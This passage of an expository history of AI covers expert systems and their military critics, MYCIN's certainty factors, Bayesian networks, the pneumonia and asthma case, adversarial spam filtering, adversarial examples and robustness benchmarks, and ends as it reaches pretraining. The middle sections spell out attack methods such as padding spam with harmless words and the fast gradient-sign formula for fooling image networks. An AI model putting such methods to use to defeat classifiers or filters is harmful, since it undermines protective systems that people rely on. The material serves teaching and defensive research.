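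Ornstein, Smith and Suchman belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed this use of AI. In their essay, they agreed that war was unpredictable but saw this as a reason not to rely on expert systems, which lacked the common sense of a small child and were liable to go wrong when something unexpected happened. American missile-warning systems had already raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded on the wrong drive. People had prevented a counterattack each time because they had time to use their judgement. Ornstein and colleagues accepted that AI was a powerful technology, but objected that the plan promised reliable decisions in conditions where neither computers nor people might be able to make them.

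They also quoted a newspaper account of a 1984 Senate hearing on space-based lasers, which might have to fire too quickly for the White House to decide. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

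Those lasers belonged to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The initiative was run separately from Strategic Computing, whose former leaders later insisted that the two were unconnected. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, observers linked them from the start, partly because a missile shield would need the kind of computing DARPA was paying for.

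Parnas wrote his essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the missile-defence programme. He had done military research for years and had no general objection to it. Most of his argument applied to any software for the shield, because nobody could test such software under realistic conditions or correct it before the war was over. But he singled out rule-based programming as "dangerous", because the rules that developers obtained by interviewing people turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. A more basic problem was that an expert system needs an expert, and Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He based his opinion of rule-based methods on long experience and the programs he had examined, not on a measured comparison. XCON had been useful to Digital despite the faults he listed, but errors in a configuration program are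 far less serious than errors in missile defence, since the owner can fix them with some cables and a technician's visit.

Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who had become a critic, was more concerned with how such a system affected the people around it. In *Thinking machines* he traced the difficulty to a philosophy of "patchwork rationality", which he thought was a deeper cause than any detail of circuits or logic. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports his view that expert systems could isolate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. A specialist who supplies a rule is not present when the program applies it, perhaps years later and in circumstances the specialist would have recognized as different. Winograd pointed to the moonrise alarm, which the programmer had not anticipated, and argued that expert systems greatly increased the potential for such errors.

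Other computer scientists viewed the programme more favourably. *Strategic computing at DARPA* described it as ambitious and perhaps overscheduled but "basically sound". The assessment appeared in the same journal that first published the essay by Ornstein and colleagues.

Events did not settle the argument. As Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the Strategic Defense Initiative was never built, so nobody learned whether its software would have worked. Strategic Computing changed direction repeatedly and merged into a wider effort on supercomputers and networks after about 1990. War on the Rocks puts its cost at more than $1 billion and says that it promised too much and delivered too little. *Computer technology*, a review of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, says that calling the programme a failure is misleading. Both judgements concern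 the return on research money and do not test the critics' main claim, which was about giving such systems control of critical decisions in a war.

### Why the market fell

The commercial boom ended in the late 1980s without a famous accident. Russell and Norvig's textbook attributes the collapse to extravagant promises that companies could not keep and to the difficulty of building and maintaining expert systems for complex subjects. Upkeep was probably the more lasting problem. A customer who bought a system to replace a scarce specialist still needed specialists to revise its rules and programmers who could predict the effects of each revision. Digital could afford this because XCON saved it millions of dollars a year, but many companies had no application that valuable.

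Changes in hardware added to the collapse. Many developers had worked on expensive machines designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. From about 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs, and much of the market for Lisp machines disappeared.

Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, recalls that expert systems and other work on explicit symbols made considerable progress during the 1980s, while interest grew in statistical methods and neural networks. Statistical methods and neural networks offered a way around a limitation that McCarthy had noticed in MYCIN. The program collected many facts about each patient but never compared one patient with another, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from its own cases, and people had to find and correct its errors themselves.

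## Statistical learning: rules replaced by patterns in data

Unlike MYCIN, statistical learning compares past cases with one another and fits a calculation to their outcomes. The approach spread from the late 1980s, and Dhar attributes its rise to better databases, the internet and the growing volume of recorded transactions.

### From certainty factors to Bayesian networks

MYCIN's builders had defined their certainty factors in terms of probability. A positive factor was the share of the gap between the current probability and 1 that a piece of evidence closed, and a negative factor was the share of the current probability that it removed. David Heckerman of Stanford tested this definition in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1980s paper posted online in 2013. He took a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4, one supporting fact with a factor of 0.7 and one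 opposing fact with a factor of −0.5. If the supporting fact comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the opposing fact comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formula for combining evidence, which its builders had offered as an approximation, gave the same total in either order but did not follow from the definition.

Heckerman then worked out which probabilistic interpretations could have the properties the builders wanted, such as giving the same result whatever the order of the evidence. All of them required the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether the hypothesis is true, one piece of evidence must provide no information about another. MYCIN's rules implicitly assumed this, because each rule's factor stayed the same whatever else the program had established. Heckerman also showed that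 the scheme fails when exactly one of three or more hypotheses must be true, as is usually the case when identifying an organism.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of patients have an infection, and that fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Chills depend only on fever, occurring in 50% of patients with a fever and 2% of those without. A patient with a fever then has a 47% chance of being infected. If the patient also has chills, the chance should still be 47%, because the fever already accounts for them. A calculation that counts chills as independent evidence gives 84%.

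A Bayesian network avoids this double counting by stating which facts depend on which. It is a diagram with an arrow into each variable from every variable that directly influences it, called its parents, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of facts is the product of the relevant entries:

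P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

In the example, one arrow runs from infection to fever and another from fever to chills. Because no arrow joins infection directly to chills, the network gives the correct 47%.

Specialists could draw the arrows and fill in the tables, but a program could also derive both from data. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one such procedure, K2. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the arrow that most improves a score of how well the network accounts for the records, and stops when no addition would raise the score.

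### Translation from paired texts

Language offered a harder test, because linguists had spent decades writing grammar rules for translation programs. Around 1990 Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues at IBM built a translator that used none. They trained it on the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

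P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term measures how plausible e is as English, and the program estimated it from English text. The second measures how likely e is to correspond to f, and the program estimated it from the paired sentences.

The program's training data did not mark which words matched. Suppose the data contains only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first the program treats every match within a pair as equally likely. But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, so the probability of that match rises, and "maison" becomes the better match for "house". The estimated probability that "house" becomes "maison" is 50% after one pass through the pairs and 57% after two, and it approaches 100% with further passes.

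The same procedure learned that the most likely French for "hear" was "bravo". That was a good translation in parliament, where members shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval, but it would be wrong in a letter from an audiologist.

### Average error and the held-out test

Most statistical learning has the same aim, which is to make the average error on a set of examples as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

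Here xᵢ stands for the facts of case i, yᵢ for the outcome, and f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction. The loss L penalizes the difference between the prediction and the outcome. If L is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is the error rate. The method works for any recorded outcome, from deaths in hospital to clicks on a web page.

A low error on the training examples proves little. A program that merely stored every example would make no errors on them and be useless on a new case. Developers therefore set some cases aside, train the model on the rest and measure its error on the cases they held out. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how far to trust the result. For n independent test cases,

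P(|measured error rate − true error rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, ε is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 cases. The formula applies equally to a ten-parameter model and to a model that nobody can interpret.

The expert systems described earlier had no comparable guarantee. The blinded study of MYCIN used ten cases. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, the formula would have given a margin of error of 43 percentage points.

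The guarantee holds only if developers do not use the test cases to build the model or to choose between models. A team that compares eight models and wants the one-point margin to hold for all of them at once needs about 28,800 cases. More importantly, the test cases must also come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on.

Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of routine patients and 30% of complicated ones. On a test set with 95% routine patients, its error rate is 3.4%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are complicated, it is 16%. Testing the model on a million more cases with the original mix would only measure the 3.4% more precisely. This kind of difference between the test data and the data in use is called distribution shift. Dhar notes that a pneumonia model trained on one hospital's cases might not transfer even to a nearby hospital.

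### The pneumonia study

Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. In the 1990s Cooper and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Pittsburgh, tried to identify patients who could safely recover at home. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. The others included Bayesian networks, a rule learner and a neural network with about 600 weights.

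The researchers judged each model by the death rate among patients it predicted would survive. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other over the range tested. Cooper and colleagues estimated that distinguishing the other models from logistic regression would take about 450,000 cases on average. They also acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the researchers who built the logistic regression had selected its candidate variables using all 14,199 records, including the test cases.

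The rule learner produced if-then rules like MYCIN's, but it learned them from the records. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give an example of a rule that labels patients low risk if they are under 23 and have a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. They also varied the penalty for giving a "low risk" label to a patient who died, relative to the penalty for giving a "high risk" label to a survivor. The table gives four of their results on the 4,352 test patients.

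| Relative penalty for missing a death | Patients labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 1 | 16.9% |

With equal penalties, the rules were right about nine patients in ten but classified 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk. Their accuracy was high because most patients survive, and labelling everyone low risk would have been right 89.6% of the time. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% in the low-risk group. The rules achieved this at a relative penalty of 30, but their accuracy was then below 50%.

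On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention this rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original study, describes it. The paper explains that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, asthmatics are at much higher risk. A doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that kept their death rate low.

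The records showed asthmatics' risk of death under the usual hospital care, but the decision whether to admit them depended on their risk at home. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had data only on hospital patients, and randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have been unethical. The held-out test could not expose the problem, because doctors had treated the asthmatics among the test patients in the same way. Learning the asthma pattern would have raised a model's score on that test.

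### Why the researchers passed over the neural network

The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network had certainly found it too. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma variable, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had seen. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women with pneumonia. If these women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk and recommended sending them home. The 1997 paper had already noted that it was difficult to inspect a trained network or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

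The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model made the same error about asthma, but the error was in a single visible weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

Logistic regression, the readable model, predicted deaths less well than the neural network. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, while on the dataset of 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. With the larger gap, giving up the network could also have harmed patients, because logistic regression was worse at identifying those at high risk.

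Two of the researchers later emphasised different goals. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper (2005) argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. Caruana (2017) described an imaginary medical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports Caruana's view, since higher accuracy on the same hospital records would not have removed the error. Cooper's concern still matters, because a model that experts can understand can still predict poorly.

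On this problem, a more accurate readable model largely removed the conflict. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which gives each fact about a patient its own risk curve and adds the results. They also included a few terms for pairs of facts. The model scored 0.857 on the 14,199 patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the model matched the best of the 1990s neural networks.

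The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had not recognised either of these two additional patterns, although it had several readable models to examine. The team's fear of further hidden faults was therefore reasonable, but having a readable model had not been enough to find them.

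*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) retells the case and concludes that a model may often rely on complex correlations as long as they are not misleading. Whether a correlation misleads depends on how it is used. A hospital could use the asthma pattern to forecast deaths under its existing treatment policy, but not to decide whether to change that policy.

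### Spam filters and their opponents

Unlike sick patients, spammers try to defeat a model by altering the data it classifies. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that essentially all data-mining methods assumed that the process producing the data was independent of the person analysing it. In spam filtering, fraud detection and counter-terrorism, however, opponents change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a model's performance can fall quickly once it is in use.

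The naive Bayes filter described earlier shows how such an attack works. For a message with two suspicious words, it calculated odds of 60 to 1 in favour of spam, or a probability of about 98%. Suppose the spammer adds two harmless words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each word divides the odds by ten, which leaves 0.6 to 1, or about 38%. The advertisement is unchanged, but a filter that blocks anything above 50% now lets it through. Spammers did use this trick, sometimes adding whole paragraphs of unrelated text. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, gives an equivalent example from banking, in which a fraudster who learns that large transactions attract attention starts making smaller ones more often.

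Spammers cause distribution shift deliberately. A filter with an average error rate of 1% works well if its errors are random, but a spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times. Developers usually responded by collecting new examples and rebuilding the filter by hand. This took time and labelled mail, and spammers could change their wording again faster than developers could retrain the filter.

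Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The spammer gains by getting a message past the filter, but the more heavily an advertisement is disguised, the less it sells. The researchers calculated the spammer's best way of altering each message given this trade-off, then built the filter that performed best against that strategy. This filter could classify an innocent-looking message as probable spam if it resembled what a spammer would produce by disguising an advertisement. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the ordinary way.

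The method depended on accurate assumptions about the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, but real spammers usually have to learn about it by sending messages and seeing what gets through. A spammer with different costs, or with a trick the researchers had not listed, could still get past the filter. A decade later, the same problem arose with images altered to make neural networks misclassify them.

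### Calibrated risks and unwritten decisions

A great safety advantage of statistical models was that people could check their estimates of uncertainty. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of death die, and likewise at other levels of risk. Nobody could check MYCIN's certainty factor of 0.7 in this way, because it represented a change in belief, not a predicted frequency.

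Calibrated probabilities also separate the prediction from the decision. If missing a death is 30 times as bad as keeping a survivor in hospital unnecessarily, it makes sense to label a patient low risk only when the probability of death is below 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. A hospital that weighs the errors differently can use the same model with another threshold. Ambrosino and colleagues had to learn a new set of rules for every penalty because their rule learner produced only labels, not probabilities. But like any held-out test, calibration only checks predictions against recorded outcomes, and a low predicted risk for asthmatics was calibrated on the hospital records.

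Developers could no longer trace a program's behaviour to a person who had decided on it. When a doctor objected to one of MYCIN's rules, its developers could ask the physician who had supplied the rule to justify it. But the asthma rule came from the admission decisions of doctors in dozens of hospitals, none of whom had been trying to write a rule for a computer.

Even the way those hospitals recorded test results could affect a prediction. The database showed a zero both when a result was normal and when nobody had done the test. Caruana and colleagues found that their model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked well. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, even its sickest patients would be recorded as zero, and the model would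 assign them a lower risk too.

People still chose the inputs to these models. For the pneumonia study, clinical experts selected 46 variables from more than 250 and divided the continuous ones into medically meaningful ranges. Dhar calls this work a new bottleneck. Before a model could use a scan, somebody had to describe it in terms such as "large spots on the liver". The work was slow and expensive, but it gave every input a name. The researchers could notice the asthma rule because a column in their data was labelled "asthma".

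## Deep neural networks: learned features and unexpected errors

A deep neural network learns both the features that describe its data and how much weight to give each one. Until about 2012, most builders of image-recognition programs designed the features themselves. They wrote procedures that summarised a photograph, for example as a histogram of its colours, and then fitted a statistical model to the summaries. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, note that a person can often interpret a single hand-designed feature. A deep network starts from the raw pixels and develops its own features during training, and these features have no names.

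### One layer and the error signal

A layer turns one list of numbers, x, into another, h:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, b holds one adjustable constant per unit, and the maximum replaces any negative total with zero. In an image network, a row with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large number where a bright area meets a dark one, so the unit detects an edge. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it has to learn each kind of edge only once. The next layer can combine edges into corners, and later layers can respond to patterns such as fur or wheels. The maximum is essential because without it, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

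Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a stack of layers contributed to an error. For example, suppose a network has two layers, with one unit in each and no constants. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. If the right answer is 2, the network's output is too high by 1.

The calculation starts from that error and works backwards. The second weight multiplied a 1, so its share is 1 × 1 = 1. The first unit affected the output through a weight of 3, so the error signal reaching it is 1 × 3 = 3. The first weight multiplied an input of 2, so its share is 3 × 2 = 6. If training lowers each weight by a hundredth of its share, the weights become 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls to about 2.63. Nobody specified what the first unit should detect, and its weight changed only because the change reduced the error at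 the output.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, followed by layers that combined information from the whole image. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet got all five wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed. AlexNet's figure came from averaging several networks, but the gap was far larger than averaging could explain.

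Backpropagation was already in use in the 1980s, but Krizhevsky and colleagues later recalled that it had fallen well short of its advocates' expectations. By 2012, datasets and networks were larger and hardware was faster. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and could have memorised a small collection of photographs, but ImageNet was large enough to make general patterns more useful. Training on that many photographs took a huge amount of arithmetic, and graphics processors, developed for video games, could do thousands of the multiplications at once. Two of them trained AlexNet in under a week.

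The third change made many layers trainable. Older networks often used an S-shaped function instead of the maximum, and the usual one has a slope of at most 1/4. The error signal is multiplied by the slope at each layer, so seven layers shrink it at least 16,384-fold, ignoring the effect of the weights. The maximum has a slope of 1 for any unit with a positive total, so it passes the signal back without shrinking it.

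### How tiny changes add up

A year after AlexNet's win, Szegedy and colleagues reported a failure that its average accuracy had not shown. They took an image x that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to a wrong class. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, including AlexNet. The changes were hardly visible, yet AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples.

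Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although these remained easy to read. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks. A set made to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100 units per layer, which had made no errors on the original images. An attacker might therefore be able to create adversarial examples using a substitute network, without access to the target network.

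Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster way to find these changes:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, J is the network's error on image x with correct label y, and θ stands for the weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ is how fast the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes it, as in training, but the attacker changes the image instead of the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε.

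A model that merely adds up weighted pixels shows why this works. The most damaging change moves each pixel by ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. If there are n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by

ε × m × n

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. A positive score means "3" and a negative score means "7". The image scores +1, which logistic regression converts into a 73% probability of a 3. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2, to −1, and the probability of a 3 falls to 27%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.02. With 46 inputs, as in the pneumonia study, even changing every input in the worst direction would shift the score by less than 0.01.

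Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real model of this kind on handwritten 3s and 7s. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. They also demonstrated the attack on GoogLeNet, a much deeper network that classifies photographs, using an ε of 0.007, the smallest step in the image's digital encoding.

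They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. If the explanation were right, a network would act as a single linear function between an image and its altered version. But the two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum, but the reason the attack works on deep networks must be more complicated.

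### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are often responding to something real. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

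average of min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, where γ > 0

Ordinary training reinforces useful features, whether or not they are robust. A faint texture that helps to separate cats from dogs lowers the error, just as ear shape does, even if no person could notice the texture and an attacker could easily reverse it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing network put it in the next class on the list, then gave it that class's label. A picture of a cat, for instance, was labelled "deer". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose each image's new class at random instead, accuracy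 was 63.3%. Normal training gave 95.3%.

A network that had learned only the visible content would have called cats deer and scored close to zero. The new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar faint patterns.

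Other researchers reproduced the main results, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), but several disputed the interpretation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random labels, but he found no such effect in the version that always moved to the next class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network could learn the real task even from unaltered images that were all mislabelled. The experiment may therefore be one case of a wider effect, in which a network's mistakes reveal what it has learned.

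Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that fooled their target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real task. These examples exploited quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to explain every adversarial example. They argued that fixing such bugs would not remove the problem, because the useful patterns would remain.

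Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that very weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly manipulate patterns in the data. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, about 86% of the bug-like examples went back to their correct class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

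It is still uncertain how real the hidden patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with training methods that do not use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, in the worst of four methods, images containing only the non-robust patterns gave 31% of the accuracy of normal images. Images with only robust patterns gave 79%. Li and colleagues concluded that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest another cause, which is that networks store more features than they have separate directions for, so a small change can disturb many features at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the formula for such an attack does not establish that superposition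 causes the vulnerability.

### Shortcuts

A network can rely on the wrong pattern even when no one is attacking it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning come from relying on shortcuts, patterns that give the right answer on the training and test data but have little to do with the task. For example, networks have recognised objects by their background, and then failed when the same objects appeared somewhere else.

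In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC, the ranking score used earlier for the pneumonia models, was 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

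Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.86. Networks could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, partly from details such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. The network had probably learned some genuine signs of disease, since 0.82 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but its score on the first two systems greatly overstated its skill. The asthma rule reflected a similar accident of hospital practice, but this shortcut was harder to spot because X-rays have no column labelled "hospital".

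### A different kind of brittleness

Expert systems also failed without warning, but their builders could list what the rules covered. McCarthy could see that MYCIN had no concept of death and predict that its advice on cholera would be dangerous. No one could have learned from reading AlexNet's 60 million weights that adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a bus could make the network classify it as an ostrich.

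Testing cannot produce the list either. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a single picture has 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions. To a person, nearly all of them look the same. A held-out test can still measure a network's average error, but random sampling practically never finds the rare versions that an attacker would look for.

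Deep neural networks made unexpected errors, but they recognised ordinary photographs far better than any rules people had managed to write. The average error is what matters for sorting holiday pictures, but rare failures matter more when somebody profits from causing them, or when a shortcut the network has learned affects every patient in a hospital.

### Robustness research in 2025 and 2026

The main defence is still adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014. They trained the network on both normal images and altered versions of them, giving equal weight to the errors on each. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network remained highly confident when it was wrong. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error rate close to 90%.

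Many other defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later researchers broke in this way. In response, researchers created RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024, with the best ordinary classifiers. The table gives averages for the models tested against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

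| Images | Largest change, on a scale of 255 | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, was right on 93.6% of normal images but only 75.28% under attack. The defence also lowers accuracy on normal images, although part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models use stronger designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 percentage points.

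Even these figures may be too favourable. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that training on very large sets of artificial images can make models look more robust than they are, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate the guarantees developers draw from them. The leaderboard also covers only small changes to pixels, and a model that resists those may still fail because it relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's metal marker.

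*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress as slow even on these "toy" problems and predicts that language models will be harder. With an image classifier, researchers can at least agree that an attack succeeds if it causes a wrong label by changing the image by no more than ε. A request to a language model can be reworded in countless ways, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

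## Pretraining: how one model came to do many tasks

AlexNet could sort photographs into 1,000 categories and do nothing else. Schneider notes that developers had to collect labelled examples and train it further to make it recognise a new category. The builders of every system described so far chose a task first, then wrote the rules or gathered the cases for it. With pretraining, developers now train a large network on a broad collection of text before anyone has decided which tasks it will do.

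### Predicting the next token

The usual training task is to predict how a text continues. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t. A token adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the network gave it a low probability.

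Dhar uses the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was tired". Suppose a partly trained network gives "it" a probability of 40% after "because", then "was" 80% and "tired" 10%. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.92, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make "tired" more likely in similar contexts. If its probability rises to 30%, the average loss falls to 0.78. The next word in the text is always the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect.

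Grammar alone is little help to a network in predicting the last word of a sentence. "Tired" suits a chicken and "wet" suits a road, so a network predicts better if it has some internal record of what chickens and roads are like. Similarly, being able to add would lower its loss on a page of sums. Dhar reports a conjecture by Bowman that the prediction task happened to be difficult enough to force networks to learn a great deal about the world. If the conjecture is right, it explains why such networks have learned so much, but developers cannot use it to determine what any particular network has learned.

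Most of these networks are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens it can use, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it mixes in. At "tired", the best match might be "chicken", while at "wet" it might be "road". A word's numbers therefore depend on the words around it. Earlier methods gave each word one fixed list, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare, which limits how much text a transformer can process at once.

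### From fine-tuning to prompting

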